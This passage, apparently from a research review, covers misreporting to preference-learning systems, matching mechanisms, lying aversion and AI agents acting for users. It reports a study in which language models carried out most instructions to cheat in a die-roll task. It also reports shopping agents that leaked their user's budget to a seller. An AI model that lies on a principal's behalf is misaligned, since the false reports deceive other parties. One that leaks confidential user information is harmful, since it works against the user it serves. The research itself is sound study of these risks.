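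Cai and Wang classified about three-quarters of participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they were told. More sophisticated senders exaggerated by the amount they wanted to shift the receiver's choice, and more sophisticated receivers subtracted that amount. The pattern did not fade over 31 rounds. It also persisted when senders had only uncertain information, which suggests that receivers were not simply deferring to an expert. Average earnings were still close to the theoretical prediction, probably because the gains and losses from mismatched pairs roughly canceled out.

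Later experiments had similar results. According to *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2025), 25 years of this research has found little or no support for the predicted intervals. Senders tend to add some amount to the truth, which lets receivers infer more than they could in equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same tendency among Taiwanese participants, but behavior came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three possible numbers instead of five. The difficulty of working out the best lie may therefore explain some of the overcommunication. A dislike of lying may also contribute.

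If most users exaggerate by about the same amount, a value learner can estimate that amount and subtract it. But it would also subtract it from honest users' reports. In Cai and Wang's data, the average true number behind the message "5" was 3.25, so a receiver's best choice would have been about 3, which is much too low for senders who really had a 5. Honest users who notice such a correction have a reason to start exaggerating.

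### Language models as senders

Users increasingly have AI agents speak for them, which makes a language model the sender. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game, giving each a number between 0 and 1 to report and a stated preference for a somewhat higher action. The paper studies AI advisers that might mislead users, but the game is the same when the model represents the user.

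The models typically announced the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages were within 0.002 of that sum. This exaggeration gains nothing, because a receiver who has seen a few messages can subtract the bias and recover the truth. On a scale where 1 means messages reveal everything, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the most informative equilibrium allows 0.18. (These averages leave out one model that often broke the required format.) Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. The models trained to reason at length were capable of strategic vagueness but did not use it unprompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, they often named a correct interval, with rates from 20 to 99 percent of messages.

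Agents that learn from rewards may behave differently. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) simulated a sender that learns by trial and error which messages work best for it, facing a receiver who always knows its current habits. The sender sent the same message for all values above some threshold. Below the threshold, it kept inflating its messages without ever settling on a fixed pattern, and the receiver kept adjusting. Still, at any given moment the receiver could infer values below the threshold almost perfectly from the messages, and both sides did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

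### Shopping agents that reveal what their user would pay

Telling an agent one's true limit is safe only if the agent can keep it from the other side. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could work out a buyer's limit from the way the agent shops. They had one copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 buy headphones from another in a conversation of up to four turns each. A third copy then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

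Some buying agents received one of six budgets between 50 and 500 dollars, with strict instructions to keep it confidential. Others received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile with an expensive listening setup. The researchers matched each description to one of those budgets but did not tell the agent which.

| | Estimate when the target was $50 | Estimate when the target was $500 | Rise in the estimate per extra dollar of target |
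|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential budget | $111 | $222 | $0.21 |
| Description of the customer | $88 | $510 | $1.00 |

The agents that had no number to hide revealed far more. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another 40 dollars, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and did not object to a price of 400 dollars. The rise per dollar was still 0.93 after Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the customer's job, possessions and habits from the transcripts. It was 0.85 when they instead removed all financial language from the descriptions before the agents saw them.

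These results come from a single model. The researchers set the target amounts using their own judgment of what such customers would pay, so the experiment shows that one copy of the model could infer the type of customer another copy was playing, but not that it could infer what a real person would spend. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions to the agent cannot stop the leak, but they did not test this directly, since the agents with descriptions were not told to be discreet. An agent that knew to ask the same questions for every customer might reveal less.

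If sellers set prices this way, users have a reason to understate their means to their own agent, even if it is entirely on their side. The music enthusiast in the experiment had a target of 300 dollars, and the third model's estimate averaged 377. This customer could have lowered the estimate to about 163 by posing as the young marketing professional who also cares about sound. But the agent uses the same description to choose the headphones, so it might pass over the pair the customer would have liked best.

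No one has yet measured whether people do this. The simulated buyers had little to gain from it, because the seller had fixed prices and could offer at most a 10 percent discount. A real seller also could not simply charge the estimate. The average estimate for a consultant with a target of $200 was $260, and asking that much would have lost the sale.

Alavi and Nozari propose three defenses but tested none of them. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before it reaches the agent that talks to the seller. The agent could present a different persona in each session. Or a service could pool many buyers so that the seller can't link a conversation to a person. All three give up some personalization or consistency for privacy.

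### Duties of loyalty

Another approach is to change the system's objective by law. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, argue that companies that develop or run AI agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers owe their clients. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. It has four parts:

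- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They must not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to something else.
- In sensitive areas such as finance, they must get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

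The main example is Amazon, whose shopping agent can also buy from competing websites. Users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether advertising affects its recommendations.

In the Crawford–Sobel model, disclosure alone would not make users honest, because both sides already know the difference between their objectives and the user exaggerates anyway. The ban on steering does more because it reduces that difference. Cutting the difference, b, from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the number of usable messages from two to three and roughly halves the system's loss. The limit on data use commits the company not to use what users say against them later, so users can speak more freely.

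None of this would stop the leak that Alavi and Nozari found. Their buying agent was loyal, but the seller still learned about the customer from an ordinary conversation. A duty that binds only the agent's own company leaves the seller free to use what it learns. Protecting the customer would therefore also require limits on personalized pricing or one of the technical defenses.

It is also unclear who should owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that agency law assumes one agent serving one principal, whereas the companies that train, host and build an AI agent, and those that supply its tools, all shape what it does. Enforcement is also difficult. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users would rarely notice a breach and would usually lose too little to sue over, so they also want regulators involved. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers a framework for testing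 whether agents' observable conduct is loyal, which regulators could use.

In the United States, such a duty is only a proposal. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense. Warner released the bill in June 2026, and it was still a discussion draft as of August.

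## Misreporting when honesty is the best strategy

Removing the reason to misreport makes people honest only if they realize that it is gone. Economists have tested this most thoroughly with deferred acceptance, a rule that assigns students to schools and new doctors to hospitals in several countries. Applicants cannot gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, but many do anyway.

### How deferred acceptance works

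David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1962. Applicants and programs rank each other, and a computer then works through a series of applications. Everyone applies to the first program on their list. Each program holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the others, who apply to the next program on their lists. A full program drops someone it was holding if it receives an application from someone it ranks higher. The places become final only when no one has another application to make.

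Suppose three programs have one place each:

| Applicant or program | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | North, South, West |
| Ben | North, West, South |
| Cal | South, North, West |
| North | Cal, Ben, Ann |
| South | Ann, Cal, Ben |
| West | Ann, Ben, Cal |

1. Ann and Ben apply to North, and Cal applies to South. North holds Ben and rejects Ann.
2. Ann applies to South, which takes her and drops Cal.
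3. Cal applies to North, which takes Cal and drops Ben.
4. Ben applies to West, which has a free place.

Ranking North first did not hurt Ann's chances at South, which considered her application in the second round just as it would have in the first. Under the Boston mechanism, an older rule named after the city's school system, places become final in every round. North would have taken Ben in the first round and South would have taken Cal, leaving Ann with West. She could have secured South by ranking it first. Unlike deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism therefore rewards applicants for using their first choice on a program they can realistically get.

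Under deferred acceptance, everyone else's lists determine which programs are open to Ann. Here she can get South or West, but no list she submits would get her North. The rule gives her whichever open program she ranks highest. All strategyproof rules share this menu property. Under deferred acceptance it holds only for the side that applies, so programs can sometimes gain by misreporting.

The result is also stable, meaning that no applicant and program would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Ann and Cal would like to swap places, but if they did, Ben and North would prefer each other to their matches.

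Real systems often depart from the pure rule. The US residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals, lets couples apply together. Li reports that in computer experiments, an applicant in that match had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying. Many school systems limit how many schools a student can list, so a student may benefit from leaving out a favorite they are unlikely to get. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that even then, ranking the listed schools in a false order never helps.

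### Applicants who turned down free money

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a real applicant's list is false, because they do not know what the applicant wants. Graduate psychology admissions in Israel were an exception, because some programs offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious, carried no obligations, and were worth about $2,000 to $23,000 a year for master's students. Almost anyone who wants the place should prefer it with the money.

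*“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a program that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5 percent), the applicant ranked an unfunded place above the funded version or left the funded version out. Every email and letter from the matching system advised applicants to report their true preferences, and a pop-up warned those who ranked only one version. A general dislike of scholarships cannot explain all of these lists, because 24 of the 289 lists that included several such programs put the funded version first for one program but not for another.

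These errors rarely changed the result. Between 3 and 10 of the 130 people who made them lost a scholarship, depending on how high they would otherwise have ranked it. Most of the others would not have won one anyway.

Hungary has a much larger system, with about 100,000 applicants for bachelor's degrees each year. Applicants there also rank funded and unfunded places separately, and adding the funded version of a program already on the list costs nothing. The system charges for long lists, so it is not fully strategyproof, but ranking the unfunded version of a program above the funded one can never help. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 percent of applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. In 12.3 to 18.7 percent of these cases, the applicant would have had a better result by not doing so,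 and the average loss was 6,600 dollars. Between 1 and 2 percent of all applicants therefore lost substantial sums.

In an earlier working paper, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), Shorrer and Sóvágó found that the errors benefited other applicants. The lost waivers tended to pass from richer students to poorer ones. More students were also admitted overall, because some applicants had listed only funded places and would not have been admitted without one of these waivers.

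Both countries' figures are minimums for misreporting as a whole. Someone who ranked their second-favorite university first would look honest in these data.

### New doctors in a mock residency match

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, avoided the problem of unknown preferences by paying people according to where they matched. They recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their lists to the real residency match and did not yet know the results. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places in five imaginary programs. A match was worth a gift card of $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on the program, and failing to match was worth $5. The experiment used the standard algorithm behind the real match, and every student had some chance at every program.

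The best strategy was to list the programs in order of value, but 23.3 percent of the students did not. About two-thirds of these students listed all five programs in the wrong order, and most of the rest left programs out. Students who misranked earned 18.20 dollars on average, compared with 22.80 for those who ranked honestly. Part of this difference came from test scores, which the researchers had assigned at random. Students with low scores misranked more and also had worse chances.

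The experiment seems to reflect what students do in the real match. Among those who admitted to misreporting their preferences there, 33 percent also misranked in the experiment, compared with 22.6 percent of the others.

### Teaching the rule and teaching that it is safe

A natural remedy is to explain the rule better. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested this with 542 people, some recruited online and the others at Cornell University. Each participant competed with three computerized players for four prizes over ten rounds. The prizes were worth different amounts of money, which the participant could see before ranking them. Everyone faced the same rule, but they first received one of five descriptions of it:

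- The traditional description explained the rounds of applications.
- The full menu description explained how to work out which prizes were open to the participant, and said they would get the one they ranked highest.
- The short menu description said the same but left out how to work out which prizes were open.
- The textbook description said that the prize a participant gets from a ranking is always at least as high on that ranking as the prize any other ranking would get them.
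- The minimal description said only that the process tries to give people prizes they rank highly.

None of the descriptions advised participants how to rank. After the ten rounds, participants answered 18 questions about strategyproofness.

| Description | Average score on the questions | Rounds with an honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 56% | 56% |
| Full menu | 58% | 50% |
| Short menu | 71% | 59% |
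| Textbook | 62% | 53% |
| Minimal | 54% | 48% |

After people were trained in the traditional procedure, 76 percent of them worked out the whole result correctly at the first attempt in the final exercise. But the group scored about the same on strategyproofness as people who knew almost nothing about the rule. More than half of the group believed the opposite of the truth about how to rank and got all five practical questions wrong, such as whether they should consider other people's rankings when choosing their own.

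The short menu description works better because the argument for honesty takes only one sentence. A participant's list cannot change which prizes are available to them, and an honest list gets them the best of those prizes. The full version contains the same argument, but the calculations make it hard to see.

Better understanding hardly changed average ranking behavior, partly because a little understanding made no difference. Participants with low or middling understanding scores ranked honestly about half the time, while those who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent mostly ranked honestly in 80 to 100 percent of rounds. The short menu description moved more people over this threshold than any other description, but most stayed below it. Gonczarowski and colleagues did not assign understanding at random, so some of the jump may reflect other differences between those who understood and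 those who did not.

Explaining incentives can even make reports less accurate. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) studied a payment rule for reporting how likely an event is. Under this rule, accurate reports raise the chance of winning a prize, and in theory honesty is best even for people who dislike risk. Participants who received information about these incentives gave more false reports than those who did not, and the errors tended toward the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the bets behind the rule, most did not choose the theoretically best one. A designer who publishes a payment formula that rewards honesty may therefore get less honest answers than one who draws less attention to it.

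### Why people misrank

One explanation is that people have trouble reasoning about things they cannot see. Li's concept of obvious strategyproofness makes this precise. Honesty is obviously the best strategy if, for every lie, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of the lie, counting only results still possible when the two first call for different actions. People then don't have to think through what the others might do.

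Suppose a bidder values an item at 40 dollars in an auction where the price rises until one bidder remains. At a price of 30, quitting earns nothing, and staying in until 40 can't lose money. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an honest bid of 40 might lose, while a bid of 50 might win at a price of 10. To see that honesty is best, the bidder has to realize that whenever a bid of 50 wins at a price below 40, a bid of 40 would have won at the same price. This extra step of reasoning could explain why experiments find much more honest bidding in rising-price auctions.

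Deferred acceptance fails Li's test. If Ann truthfully ranks North first, she might end up at West, and if she lies and ranks South first, she might get South. To see that the lie can't help her, she has to compare the two lists case by case. According to Rees-Jones and Skowronek, no stable matching rule is obviously strategyproof, so a designer who needs stability cannot avoid this problem.

An experiment by Li with a much simpler rule supports this explanation. People in groups of four ranked four cash prizes, and a computer then gave each person their highest-ranked remaining prize, in order of a priority score. They still had to rank the prizes before they knew which would be left, and 29 percent of the lists were false.

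Obvious strategyproofness can work on a large scale where stability is not required. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission completed a spectrum auction in which it paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. It offered each station a price that fell round by round, and the station could quit at any time and stay on the air. Few stations could have checked the algorithm that set the offers, but each could see that it should stay in while the offer was above what its rights were worth to it and quit when the offer fell below that. Li also proved that under such rules no group can misreport to the benefit of all its members.

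A second explanation is that some false lists are not mistakes. *Deferred acceptance* is strategyproof only if people care just about where they end up, not how the result compares with their hopes. Suppose an applicant values one school at 10 points more than another and has a 10 percent chance of getting into the preferred school. Ranking it first is worth 1 point on average. If missing out would cause 2 points of disappointment, the expected disappointment is 1.8 points, so the applicant does better to leave the school off the list. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) formalizes this idea and notes that it fits the data, since misranking is most common among people with low or intermediate priority who want competitive places.

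People misrank more when their chances are poor. Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misreporting was repeatedly correlated with lower cognitive ability and with expecting stronger competition. The effect of competition appears to be causal. In Li's experiment, which assigned priority scores at random, the misranking rate was more than 30 percentage points higher among people with the lowest score than among those with the highest. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024), in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, found that when Hungary sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in business, law and social science in 2012, the rate of errors in those fields more than quadrupled. They confirmed the effect with a second method.

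This pattern fits loss aversion, but it also fits people not bothering to rank something they think they cannot get. Neither explanation accounts for a result from Gonczarowski and colleagues. When participants had the highest priority for their most valuable prize, ranking it first guaranteed they would get it. They still failed to rank it first in 34 percent of those rounds, compared with 40 percent of all rounds. Ranking it first carried no risk of disappointment and money was at stake, so the most likely explanation is that they misunderstood the rule.

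Distrust of the operator seems to cause little of this misreporting. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, 97.3 percent of the students trusted the residency match to run its algorithm honestly, and the rest were not significantly more likely to misrank. In Israel, only three survey respondents blamed their scholarship errors on misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. Most gave reasons such as having little chance of a scholarship or wanting to improve their odds of admission. Distrust would still be reasonable, since the residency match once wrongly told students that honesty was the best strategy, and Google made the same false claim about its early advertising auctions.

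Those answers suggest that people bring habits from settings where strategy helps. Under the Boston mechanism, and in much of ordinary life, it makes sense to ask first for something one can get. In a 2014 survey of the Israeli applicants, 18 percent said it was an advantage to rank programs that were likely to admit them, although the organizers had told them it was not. Most of these applicants could not say what the advantage was. Medical students who expected to get their first choice in the real match were also more likely to misrank in the experiment, as one would expect if some had put a safe program first in the real match. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared people who had used a manipulable rule with people who had not.

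Good advice should change habits, and there is some evidence that it does. Medical students who had taken advice from the match's own website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly. Advice from other students made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. The 12-point difference may partly reflect that students who look up official advice are more careful to begin with.

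### Language models as applicants

An AI agent could submit the list on a person's behalf. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the roles of job seekers, students and parents in small markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and could submit any ranking. The instructions for deferred acceptance and one variant of it came from an earlier experiment with people.

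The variant, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, allows beneficial swaps like the one Ann and Cal wanted. It is not strategyproof, but people in the earlier experiment were more honest under it. In the markets that both experiments used, the shares of honest rankings were:

| Rule | Strategyproof for applicants | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
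| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | about 70% | 87% |

The models were also honest in 99 to 100 percent of cases when applicants chose in random order. Other experiments have found that only 40 to 60 percent of people are honest under this rule. The models often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and those that did often got a better place as a result.

They did worse with top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule under which applicants in effect trade their priorities with one another. Gemini was usually honest only 70 to 90 percent of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can help an applicant. Honest rankings were also about 4 percentage points less common when the market was described as one for jobs rather than schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical.

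Some of the models' honesty probably came from their training data. In their reasoning, they sometimes named the rules and noted that honesty was the best strategy, although the instructions included neither. A developer who invents a new strategyproof rule cannot count on models having this knowledge. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of such rules so that future models can draw on them.

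People with such an agent would be less likely to lose a scholarship through a ranking error, provided they tell the agent what they want. The experiment did not test whether people would do this, because the researchers gave the agents preferences directly. An applicant who thinks a scholarship is out of reach may not mention it to the agent either. Agents also make rules that are not strategyproof riskier for designers, since an agent may find a profitable lie that most people would miss.

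### What a value learner may assume

A proof that a rule is strategyproof shows that people cannot gain by lying, but a value learner cannot infer from it that they will tell the truth. In these studies, the share of false reports ranged from about a tenth in Hungary to about half in the laboratory. Reports depend on the rule people think they face, just as the music listeners adjusted their behavior to what they had heard about the algorithm.

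The errors are also biased, so collecting more reports will not average them out. People tend to play down desirable options that they think they cannot get. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out that where children have priority at their neighborhood school, taking lists at face value makes parents seem to care more about distance than they do. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* makes a similar point about affirmative action, that students from some group may want to go to a school even if they do not list it. A value learner that trusted such lists could conclude that disadvantaged people want less.

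A more cautious learner could ignore what people left out and trust only the order of what they listed. *Allocating Students to Schools* describes methods of this kind, which assume that people never choose a list when another would be at least as good in every situation and better in some. Even this assumption fails for some applicants. Of the 652 Israeli lists that included both the funded and unfunded versions of a place, 73 put the unfunded one first.

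Asking people whether they reported honestly helps only a little. Of 53 Israeli survey respondents who had misranked a scholarship, 29 admitted it, 17 denied it, and the others declined to answer or gave no clear answer. Testing whether people understand the rule is more promising, because those above the threshold were much more honest. But a developer who kept only the reports of people who passed would have an unrepresentative sample, since the online participants understood the rule less well on average than those at Cornell.

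Designers can also choose rules that make it easy to see that honesty is safe. For example, one sentence is enough to describe the menu of the median thermostat. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, the RLHF method built on medians, has no comparably short description. Raters would have to trust that honesty is close to their best strategy, and no one has tested whether they would.

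## Aversion to lying as a source of honest reports

Many people avoid misreporting, even when they expect to gain by it, because they dislike lying. Most of the theory so far leaves this out and assumes that people misreport whenever they expect to gain. A strong enough dislike of lying can keep reports fairly honest even under rules that reward misreporting.

### The private die roll

In the standard experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher report. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate how much a group lied.

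*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put the reports on a common scale, where 0 is the average report if everyone is honest and 1 is the average if everyone claims the highest payoff. The average score was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid one dollar per point, honest people would earn $3.50 on average, people who cared only about money would earn $6, and a score of 0.234 would correspond to about $4.09.

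Larger stakes made almost no difference to how much people lied, although the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. Practice did not make people lie more either. In studies where participants reported many coin flips, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 claimed to have won every time. Some people also told smaller lies than they could have. With a six-sided die, participants reported the second-highest number more often than the one time in six expected by chance.

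To find out why people hold back, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. People lied less when a computer recorded the true result, even though they faced no penalty. They lied more when good results were common. When the chance of a high-paying draw rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because claiming a common result looks less suspicious. A simple dislike of lying explains neither finding. Of the many models that Abeler and colleagues considered, only two fit all the evidence, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest. In one of them, a person's utility is

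payment − c (if the report is false) − θ × (share of liars among people who give that report),

where c is the discomfort of lying and θ measures how much the person cares about looking like a liar. With payments of 1 to 6, a version with c set at 3 comes close to the real pattern of reports. In that version, only people who rolled a 1 or a 2 ever lie, because the others have too little to gain.

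### Exaggeration that stops

A cost of lying changes what people can communicate to a system whose objective differs from theirs. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a user wants an assistant to spend b more effort than its provider would choose. If talk is free and b is 0.1, the user can convey only "this is minor" or "this matters". Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a penalty for false claims. In his main example, the user's loss becomes

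(a − t − b)² + k(x − t)²,

where a is the assistant's effort and t the provider's ideal effort, as before, x is the value of t that the user claims, and k is how much the user minds lying.

Suppose the system subtracts a fixed amount from every claim, so that claiming a little more brings that much more effort. The user raises the claim until the extra benefit, which is proportional to b, equals the extra discomfort, which is proportional to k times the exaggeration. So the user exaggerates by about b/k. If k is 1, a user with a t of 0.4 claims about 0.5, the system subtracts 0.1, and the user gets an effort of 0.4. The user gains nothing by exaggerating but cannot safely stop, because the system would take an honest 0.4 to mean 0.3.

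With the penalty, most claims reveal exactly what the user knows. Only users with t above about 0.86 can't be told apart, because they all claim the maximum. The system's average loss falls from 0.031 under cheap talk to about 0.0002, and the user's falls from 0.041 to about 0.019, even counting the discomfort of lying. When b is 0.25 or more, cheap talk conveys no information, but users who mind lying can still convey some as long as b is less than k + 1/4.

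Aversion to lying could therefore help explain the overcommunication in cheap-talk experiments. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders communicate through free messages or burn money to make their messages more credible, and found that Kartik's model fit the results best.

### People who lie only when it pays

Even a very weak dislike of lying can help a designer. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2011) call a person partially honest if they tell the truth unless a lie would get them a better outcome.

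Suppose three housemates know one another's tastes, and each tells an assistant what all three like. The assistant acts on any account that at least two of them give. If all three give the same false account, none of them can change the result alone, so people who care only about the result have no reason to stop lying. But a partially honest housemate prefers to tell the truth when lying doesn't get them a better result, so the shared lie is no longer an equilibrium if one of the three is partially honest.

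Dutta and Sen proved that, with three or more people, one partially honest person is enough for a designer to find a rule whose equilibria lead only to the desired outcomes. This holds for a wide range of goals, namely those that count an option as desirable whenever all but one person like it best. The designer doesn't need to know which person is honest.

The theorem is of limited use to value learners. When people disagree, the rule in the proof lets whoever names the highest number choose the outcome. Other economists have criticized this device as unrealistic. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which is rarely true of a chatbot's raters. Dutta and Sen note that their results do not weaken the impossibility theorems about strategyproof rules, which concern people who know only their own preferences.

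### Repullo's second equilibrium

A strategyproof rule can also have an equilibrium in which people lie. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested whether a dislike of lying steers people away from it. In their example, an employer divides a delicate task and a routine task between two workers, each of whom is either a beginner or an expert. The employer wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate task, and to split both tasks evenly when the two workers are equally skilled. Each worker reports their own level, with these payoffs:

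| Worker's true level | Worker's report | Payoff if the other reports "beginner" | Payoff if the other reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Beginner | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner | Expert | 2 | 4 |
| Expert | Beginner | 1 | 0 |
| Expert | Expert | 2 | 4 |

Experts always do better by being honest, and beginners earn the same whatever they report, so no one can gain by lying. But a beginner who claims to be an expert raises an honest coworker's payoff from 2 to 4. If every beginner does this, the workers do better as a group, no beginner gains by stopping, and the employer learns nothing about their skills.

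In 1985 the economist Rafael Repullo proved that no other rule avoids this problem. Suppose another rule has an equilibrium that gives the employer the desired result. Beginners can then send whatever messages experts send in that equilibrium. They get exactly what they got by claiming to be experts under the original rule, so they again have no reason to stop imitating experts.

Brown and colleagues recruited 159 people at Texas A&M University. Two-thirds played workers, whose levels changed at random from round to round. The rest played "staffers", who made no decisions but earned less when a beginner lied: they received $5 if the reports identified both workers correctly, $3 for one and $1 for neither.

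The experiment varied how workers entered their choice and whether they could decline to answer. Some typed "Option A" or "Option B", while others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". If a worker declined, the rule assigned them the opposite of the level their coworker reported. The option to decline made lying slightly risky, because a beginner whose coworker declined would earn 4 by being honest but only 2 by claiming to be an expert.

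| Version | Honest reports by beginners | Workers who claimed to be experts in all ten paid rounds | Staffer's average payoff compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20.2% | 67% | – |
| Full sentences | 65.2% | 17% | +$0.90 |
| Neutral labels, may decline | 26.5% | 57% | +$0.29 |
| Full sentences, may decline | 51.1% | 14% | +$0.77 |

With neutral labels and no option to decline, play matched the dishonest equilibrium in 60.8 percent of cases. Both versions with full sentences reduced the estimated likelihood of such play by 38 to 39 percentage points. Adding only the option to decline reduced it by 11 points, which was not statistically significant. Workers rarely declined, so a lie cost a beginner only a few cents on average.

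The wording clearly changed behavior, but beginners who were honest in that round gave up none of their own money, only the chance to do a coworker a favor. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit false sentence can discourage people from colluding, but not that it would stop someone with a lot to gain. Beginners may also have inferred from the sentences which answer the researchers considered proper.

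This kind of collusion is also a problem for peer prediction, where raters can all report a good experience without trying the product. A developer could ask raters to type "I tried this product and liked it" instead of pressing a button. This would be much easier than redesigning the payments, though Brown and colleagues did not test it on raters.

### Lying to a machine

People may care less about appearing honest when no person receives their report. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times at home and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each win they reported. Some reported to a person and others to a machine. If no one reports a win as a loss, the share of losing flips reported as wins is twice the share of all flips reported as wins, minus one.

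| How students reported | Estimated share of losses reported as wins |
|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 7.6% |
| Written chat with a person | 11.8% |
| Call answered by a recorded voice | 20.2% |
| Online form | 23.4% |

The presence of a person mattered more than whether students spoke or typed. Students who reported to a machine also made suspicious claims much more often. About 21 percent of them reported eight or more wins, compared with 8 percent of those who reported to a person and the 5.5 percent expected from honest reporting.

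In a second experiment, students first reported one set of flips under identical conditions, then chose whether to report another set by call or through the form. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had reported the first time. A system that collects reports through a form may therefore attract more dishonest people as well as making people less honest.

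Maréchal and colleagues collected the data for the first experiment in 2013 and 2014, using machines that could not hold a conversation. A modern chatbot might make people feel more judged. The recorded human voice did not have this effect, but Maréchal and colleagues cite another study in which a humanlike robot that watched participants reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

### Letting a machine lie

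People can also avoid telling a lie themselves by leaving it to an AI agent. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned 1 to 6 cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. That share fell to about 75 percent when they wrote rules for what a machine should report for each number, and to about 50 percent when they chose its training data. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were honest.

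Giving a vague instruction feels less like lying than giving an explicit one. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, the behavioral economist Agne Kajackaite suggests that nudging someone else to lie damages a person's self-image less than asking for the lie outright. One participant told the AI agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

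When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die-roll task, with no clear difference between instructions to people and to language models. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. Ending the instructions with an explicit ban on the particular lie reduced the models' compliance the most. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models.

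The effect of vague instructions may well outlast those models, because it comes from the people giving the instructions. A shopper who would pay 200 dollars might be ashamed to tell a store that they can pay only 120. The same shopper can ask an agent to get the best price and let it make the false claim. If a value learner receives reports only from such agents, the shopper's aversion to lying does little to keep those reports honest.

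### Lying about a preference

Unlike a preference, a die roll has a definite result that the participant has just seen. Abeler and colleagues caution that their participants had little doubt about whether they had lied. By contrast, someone who likes humor a little can say that they love it and partly believe it. No one can check an individual report of a preference, but this matters less, because no one could check individual reports in most of the die-roll studies either, and people still passed up most of the possible gain.

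The wish to appear honest probably also does less to keep preference reports truthful. Claiming a string of sixes looks suspicious because everyone knows how rare one is, but few people know how common it is to hate jokes in a chatbot's answers. Brown and colleagues come closest to testing preference reports, because a worker's level in their game also determined what the worker wanted. But the beginners who lied still had to type a false statement about a level the experiment had assigned them.

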